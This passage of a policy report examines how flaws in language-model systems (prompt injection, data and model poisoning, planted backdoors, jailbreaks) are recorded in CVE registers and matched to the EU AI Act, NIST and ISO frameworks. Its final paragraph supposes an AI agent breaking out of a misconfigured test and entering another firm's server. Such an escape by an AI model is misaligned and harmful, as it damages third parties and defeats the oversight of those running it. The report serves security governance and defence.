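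The classifications cover retirement least well. Records of flaws in abandoned software may become more common. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told the CVE Program's forum that AI tools are finding vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, though it may be unclear who should assign CVE numbers to them. Such records will do little to fill the gap for retired models, because the tools are finding faults in old code, not private data that remains in old weights.

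### When model behaviour gets a CVE number

Some of the gaps in the table follow from the rules on what qualifies for a CVE record. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping most model behaviour out of the register. It divides the CVEs that people propose for models into faults in the surrounding software, supply chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour such as memorization. NVIDIA argues that these proposals almost never involve a model failing at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, or a problem specific enough to one model for a CVE number to help users find and fix it.

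NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts the contents of a database one piece at a time. The database works as intended, and the fault lies in the application that let the attacker query it. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is likewise only applying what it learned.

The argument about specificity is stronger. If every model has the same weakness, giving each one a number tells users very little they can act on. But models differ, and if a new release revealed far more memorized text than the previous one, a number for that release would help customers decide whether to update.

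The argument about intended function is weaker. A database has a precise specification, but much of what a language model should do isn't written down. If the developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, refusing them is surely part of its intended function, and a reliable way around those refusals is a failure. For a chatbot without tools, though, that failure often won't break a security property.

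NVIDIA allows a possible exception for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because people can identify the file containing the poisoned weights and stop using it, as they would a bad version of a package. NVIDIA still thinks that checking where models come from is often the better response. By its criteria, a library that runs code hidden in a model file should get a CVE number, a model file with a planted backdoor might get one, and a model that recites personal data from its training text should not.

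In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group showed the CVE Board a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, with a focus on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. Participants discussed the need to separate vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits more precisely, and broadly supported a proposal to publish case studies. These would probably be more useful than another definition, because most of the difficulty is in borderline cases.

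CVE Program guidance that covers the use of AI to assess flaws adds a test of practical relevance. Low severity is no reason to withhold a CVE number, but assigners should not give one to a flaw that untrusted input can reach only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security importance. This could exclude some cases of excessive agency, where the harm depends on permissions that the owner granted against the maker's advice.

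### What distorts the counts

Even flaws that qualify may be missing from a study. Under the CVE Program's rules, the register covers only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so a flaw that a company finds and repairs in private may not appear in it. Keyword searches can miss more. The port tool's NVD entry contains "MCP", the name of the protocol for connecting models to tools, but not "LLM", "language model" or "prompt". Shifat and colleagues included "mcp" in their keywords. A study that left it out, perhaps because the protocol was not yet well known, would have missed the entry.

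Growth in the whole CVE register makes trends in language model vulnerabilities hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine reported 18,247 new CVE records for the first part of 2026, 27.9 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. If records about language models also rose by 28 per cent, they would only match the growth of the whole register. Much of that growth may come from better searching for vulnerabilities. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), GitHub alone has published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026, which one of its staff believes is an annual record for any assigner.

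Some of the new records are false. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Even so, the fakes reached the US government's official database. They included supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

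A batch of this size makes almost no difference to a register with more than 300,000 records, but it could badly distort a small category. Only 19 records cite CWE-1427, so if somebody added 54 invented prompt injection flaws, about three quarters of the category would be false. Careful labelling would not necessarily reveal the problem, since two people can agree on how to classify a flaw that doesn't exist. Someone has to check that the code in the report is real and behaves as described.

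Poor writing is no longer a reliable sign that a vulnerability report is false. Participants in the CVE Program's forum said that obvious junk is becoming rarer and that false reports now often look professional. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can contain fabricated evidence and exaggerate severity. Some participants had also received better reports, with more convincing demonstrations of the flaw. These are the impressions of people who chose to attend, not a measured error rate, but many of them handle such reports for a living.

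AI can also mislabel a real flaw. At the same forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research showing that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE class. They may choose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong class within it. If maintainers relied on models to fill in the CWE field, totals for a broad family such as injection might remain fairly accurate, but the split between CWE-77 and CWE-78 would be unreliable. Okeke judged the models against existing CVE labels, which also contain errors, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

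### Proposals to reform the registers

MITRE has already changed the structure of its list. It says that since version 5.0, an entry can include lifecycle phases specific to AI, list several phases in which a weakness may arise, and record that two classes overlap. MITRE uses one of the new phases, fine-tuning, in its advice on unsafe model settings. These changes should help with flaws that cross stages, but only partly, because the phases on an entry describe a class in general and someone still has to work out when a particular flaw arose.

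Many organisations will not have the new information in a convenient form for some time. MITRE also publishes version 4.21 for tools that can't yet read the new format, but it includes some of the added detail only as notes or in reduced form. Two studies that used different versions could therefore have different data on lifecycle phases for the same weakness.

Other proposals aim to keep false reports out. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described a tool called MINT to the CVE Program's forum. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the report against the project's own security policy, and gives the maintainer a summary to review. Checking for invented functions takes little work and should catch the crudest fakes. It would not catch a report that names real code but describes a flaw the code doesn't have, so MINT leaves the final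 decision to a person.

There is less agreement about how to handle records that people dispute after publication. At the October 2025 CVE Board meeting, some participants suggested that a group with several points of view should make a final ruling. Others preferred the current policy, under which a record presents both sides and users decide for themselves. Presenting both sides seems sensible for a disputed jailbreak, because the argument may be about definitions. It works poorly for an invented flaw, because the record would stay in the register and researchers would keep counting it.

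Better links between records and products would help with the port tool. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat proposed at the CVE Program's forum that each product's list of software ingredients include package URLs, which identify a package and its source in a standard form. A company could then search for the port tool and find every product that contains it. This wouldn't work for a hosted model unless the supplier revealed which version was running and when it changed.

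In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD, which it runs. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. The CVE Program's forum supported more work on data standards and processes but reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme. Some participants wanted the register to do more to show which flaws are urgent, while others wanted stability because they lacked the staff to adapt.

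Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA wants AI companies to play a larger part in the CVE Program. These companies hold most of the evidence about closed models, so records on those models are unlikely to improve much without them. But a company that assigns CVE numbers for its own products is also the first to decide whether a failure of its model counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks. If companies published how many reports they rejected and why, outsiders could at least see how much the CVE list leaves out.

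## Matching vulnerability classes to laws and standards

A company that has classified its vulnerabilities must still work out which ones the law requires it to prevent or report. Lawmakers and standards bodies rarely use the categories of CWE or OWASP, so analysts draw up crosswalks, tables that match one framework's categories to another's categories or provisions. A good crosswalk saves a lot of reading, but its author has to make many judgements that don't appear in the finished table.

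### How analysts build a crosswalk

The analyst first lists the provisions of the law or standard, splitting any article that contains several duties, and then records what each provision requires, of whom and from what date. The analyst matches each provision to a category only after recording these details, and then marks the coverage as full, partial or absent.

Matching by title is quicker but error-prone. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, describes an error in the vendor's own data. The criterion "Access to cloud customer data" in the German cloud security standard C5 requires cloud providers to notify customers within 72 hours when somebody accesses their data, but mappings from eight frameworks had treated it as a restriction on access. Software that compares wording could easily make the same mistake. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains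 how to match a new list of AI risks to an existing collection by hand or semi-automatically, and strongly recommends careful review in both cases.

Marking which frameworks cover a vulnerability also requires a rule for what counts as coverage. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven groups of standards and laws with six security goals for models that customers rent as an online service. It counts a goal as covered if a framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partially covered if the framework addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category.

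### Poisoning and prompt injection in three frameworks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to risk. It has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance in four parts (govern, map, measure and manage), with a companion profile for generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify them against it.

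Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A later paragraph requires providers to guard, where appropriate, against attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components used in training), adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

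The Act explicitly covers poisoned training data. A poisoned document in a retrieval store comes only under the article's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, because it is neither training data nor a pretrained component. NIST's profile discusses data poisoning as an information security risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on the quality and origin of data, which should make poisoning harder, but they cover data management in general and don't specifically address attacks.

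Prompt injection is harder to place in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't name it. The nearest term is "adversarial examples", described as inputs designed to make a model err. A model that follows a hidden instruction may have processed the text correctly, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the term applies. The general duty to resist unauthorised third parties is a better fit for an instruction hidden in a web page, but less so for direct injection, because a logged-in user has permission to use the system.

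The table below applies Zhou and colleagues' rule to the two classes. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | NIST framework and generative AI profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Full for training data, partial for retrieved documents | Full, with data poisoning named | Partial, through controls on data |
| Prompt injection | Partial, through adversarial examples and the general duty | Full, with direct and indirect injection named | Partial, through risk assessment and monitoring |
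| Legal force | Binding on high-risk systems, but not yet applicable | None | None, though customers may ask for certification |

A table matching vulnerabilities to laws and standards should record coverage and legal force separately, because the framework with the fullest coverage is not legally binding. Zhou and colleagues combine the two when they rate the AI Act. They rate its coverage as partial even for attacks it names, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Their stated rule doesn't include scope, and under the same rule they give OWASP's voluntary list a full rating for the goal that includes both poisoning and prompt injection.

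Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has this risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, protect them against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention poisoning or prompt injection. Adversarial testing should find many injection weaknesses, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

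### Which duties apply in December 2026

A crosswalk last updated before July 2026 can give the wrong dates for the AI Act's rules. That month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
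| AI Act, Article 15: resist attacks | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Not on the list of postponed rules, but it has little to apply to |
| AI Act, Article 53: document the model and summarise its training data | Providers of general-purpose models | Applies |
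| AI Act, Article 55: test, protect and report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | The same manufacturers | Apply from 11 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. The omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. That seems the more natural reading, although a cautious provider might prefer to report anyway.

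Many existing systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after the rules take effect. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if it later changes the system's design significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but a small security patch probably wouldn't. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

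Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. According to ComplexDiscovery, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products in general. The omnibus also copies one of its rules into the AI Act. Under this rule, a high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets certain conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, so passing ordinary software checks should not be enough if nobody has considered poisoned training data.

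ETSI's baseline requirements (EN 304 223) are a European standard, but that alone does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A harmonised standard gives that presumption once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. Batzolis and colleagues describe EN 304 223 as high-level guidance that links only partly to governance rules, so an analyst would find it easier to match the standard to a whole lifecycle phase than to a single kind of flaw.

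### Thirty-three provisions across the lifecycle

Batzolis and colleagues matched provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to the four layers that contain their 32 lifecycle stages. They then classified each provision by its main effect. Some provisions shape decisions, such as which data to collect or what the model should be able to do. Others produce evidence, such as documents, logs and incident reports.

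| Where the provision applies | Provisions | Shape decisions | Produce evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model layers | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| From the boundary between model and distribution onwards | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 33 | 10 | 23 |

They conclude that an organisation could meet every later requirement even if nobody had verified its early decisions. By the time those requirements applied, poisoned data or poor alignment would already have affected the model's weights.

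The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The printed table seems to list 33 provisions only if "MEASURE 1–2" counts as two while "Arts. 16–17" and "Arts. 72–73" count as one each. The total is 32 if every range counts as one provision and 35 if every range counts as two.

The classification also contradicts the paper's text in one place. Batzolis and colleagues say that the Act's provisions on general-purpose models produce evidence rather than shape decisions. But they place two of these provisions, on training data summaries and adversarial testing, in the data and model layers, where they count only one provision as producing evidence. If both produce evidence, at most nine of the 11 provisions in those layers shape decisions.

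The classification of some later provisions is also debatable. Batzolis and colleagues classify the Act's rule on human oversight as producing evidence, but the rule requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which is a product decision and often an expensive one. Their table, which they call a representative excerpt, also omits Article 15, the Act's main provision on attacks. Article 15 applies to both early and late stages, so including it would probably have made the contrast between them less clear.

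They acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages. They expect the main pattern to hold, and it probably would, because regulators can more easily request documents about a finished system than supervise the choice of its training data.

### Is enforcement absent upstream?

Batzolis and colleagues go further and say that enforcement is absent at the data and model layers. For the later layers, by contrast, they cite fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

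The duties on general-purpose models are a clear counterexample. Providers must publish a summary of the content used for training, and they must run adversarial tests on models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to do so up to the same €15 million or 3 per cent. It can also demand information and evaluate the model. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, those on training data will carry the same maximum fine as those on documentation.

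The omnibus gave the AI Office added powers over finished systems. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems in which the same company, or group of companies, develops both the model and the application. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, keep relevant data, and admit inspectors to its premises. If the company refuses an inspection, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A developer who builds an application on someone else's model normally remains under national supervision.

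A European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 also affects how models are trained. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The EU lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and expects providers to respond to reports that users have got around them. A jailbreak that would probably not qualify for a CVE record can therefore create a legal duty to act in this narrow area.

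Upstream enforcement is better described as "late and uneven" than "absent", but Batzolis and colleagues make a good point about timing. They describe a handover in which the data team gives the model developers records of origin, bias assessments and a training data summary. No outside body checks that these are complete before training starts. The AI Office can investigate later, when correcting a mistake may mean retraining the model. The full set of duties under Article 55 also applies only to models with systemic risk, and a published summary of training data is too general to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

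### Three crosswalks with different rows

An analyst can use a crosswalk to find gaps only in the categories its rows cover. Batzolis and colleagues organise provisions by lifecycle stage, which shows when duties arise, while Zhou and colleagues use security goals. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) starts from risks, matching 51 from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

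| | Rows | Matched to | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batzolis and colleagues | Nine governance categories, most tied to a lifecycle layer | Three frameworks | Finding when a duty arises |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six security goals | Seven groups of frameworks | Finding goals that every framework neglects |
| OWASP | 51 risks | 25 frameworks | Finding controls for a known risk |

Zhou and colleagues' most original row is "service integrity", meaning that customers get the model they pay for and an honest bill. They define the first part mathematically. For every request x in a workload:

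D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

M* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answers, and D measures the difference between their answer distributions. D must not exceed a small tolerance, ε. The second part requires the charge to match the published price for the tokens used.

None of the seven groups requires that customers be able to verify either part. OWASP's supply chain category, for example, covers malicious components but not a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. A crosswalk based on the OWASP lists would probably leave out this gap, because it would have no row for the problem.

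Zhou and colleagues' six goals are too broad for some other purposes. Prompt injection, poisoning and excessive agency all fall under the goal for the integrity of a model's behaviour, so their table can't show that Article 15 names poisoning but not prompt injection. OWASP's crosswalk lists these risks separately and would suit a security team better.

However, its size makes it hard to check. Fifty-one risks and 25 frameworks produce 1,275 pairs, before counting individual controls. pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes what appears to be the same project in April 2026, with 41 risks and 20 frameworks, or 820 pairs. If so, someone had to assess more than 450 new pairs over the next five months or so, while laws and standards were also changing.

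Errors can also occur when a list's numbering changes between editions. Zhou and colleagues use OWASP's 2025 list, in which the sixth entry is excessive agency. In the 2026 list, the sixth entry is unbounded consumption. A company that stored only "LLM06" without the year could match spending limits to a rule about an agent's permissions. OWASP says the 2026 edition has more mappings to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and CWE, but these will help only if readers know which edition each label comes from.

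### Why a match does not prove compliance

Provisions and categories rarely correspond one to one. A crosswalk on NIST's website matches the NIST framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs one NIST item, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, with five ISO controls on documenting resources, data, tools, computing systems and people. An organisation could document its data well and still lack an inventory of its AI systems.

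Another row matches NIST's item on safely retiring AI systems to an ISO control on operation and monitoring. Judging by the titles, the match is loose at best. A company that monitors its models well might still have no plan for deleting old weights or cancelling access keys.

Partial matches also become less reliable when people chain them. For example, poisoning might partly match a NIST item on third-party risk, which might partly match an ISO control on suppliers. This doesn't mean the supplier control deals with poisoning, because a company may have checked a data supplier's contract and finances without examining any documents in the dataset.

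Different analysts will also produce different tables. Zhou and colleagues had a second person independently code 30 of the 120 research papers in their study, and agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question. They report no such check for their ratings of laws and standards, where the wording leaves at least as much room for disagreement. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which lists mappings submitted by users of the framework, warns that a listed mapping between two documents does not mean that either fully covers the other.

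Compliance depends on facts about a particular system that no general crosswalk contains. SQLBot has the same missing check on SQL commands, and the same CVE record, whether a company uses it to look up sales figures or to rank job applicants. The first use probably isn't high-risk, but the second probably is, and Article 15 would apply to it from December 2027.

The project that pkgstats describes includes a web application in which users select the frameworks they follow and immediately see their gaps. This is a reasonable way to plan work, but selecting ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show whether anyone has tested an assistant against prompt injection, or whether it passed. For some attacks, there may be few defences to test. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS both list attacks that run up a customer's costs, but none of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed addresses the goal those attacks fall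 under.

### Vulnerability reports and reportable incidents

A vulnerability report describes a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, but legal reporting duties mostly start with an attack or harm.

| | What triggers it | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Disclosure of a flaw | Anyone may report to an organisation that assigns numbers | None in law |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | The manufacturer, to its national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
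| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | The provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | The provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | Normally 15 days at most, and less for a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require an attacker or a known flaw. If a hiring system rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnic origin, its provider may have to report a serious incident even though the software has no defect that could get a CVE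 number.

More often, a flaw has a CVE record but is not an exploited vulnerability that must be reported under the Cyber Resilience Act. This happens if a researcher finds SQLBot's flaw and the developers fix it before anyone exploits it. If a thief uses the flaw to copy a payroll table, a manufacturer covered by that law must send a warning once it learns of the exploitation. The company whose payroll leaked may separately have to notify its data protection authority. Article 73 would apply only if the system were high-risk and the leak met the definition of a serious incident.

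One event can therefore lead to several reports, by different companies to different authorities. The Commission's draft guidance tries to address some of this overlap. It explains how Article 73 interacts with reporting duties under other EU laws and includes a reporting template, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Researchers who combine such reports with CVE records would have to remove duplicates here too.

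None of these duties fits well when an agent breaks out of a misconfigured test and enters another firm's server through an unknown flaw. The model's provider may have to report under Article 55, but only if the damage is severe enough to count as a serious incident. The maker of the server software has to report the flaw if it is "actively exploited", which under the Cyber Resilience Act means that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The owner gave no permission, but it is unclear whether an agent trying to complete a test counts as a malicious actor.
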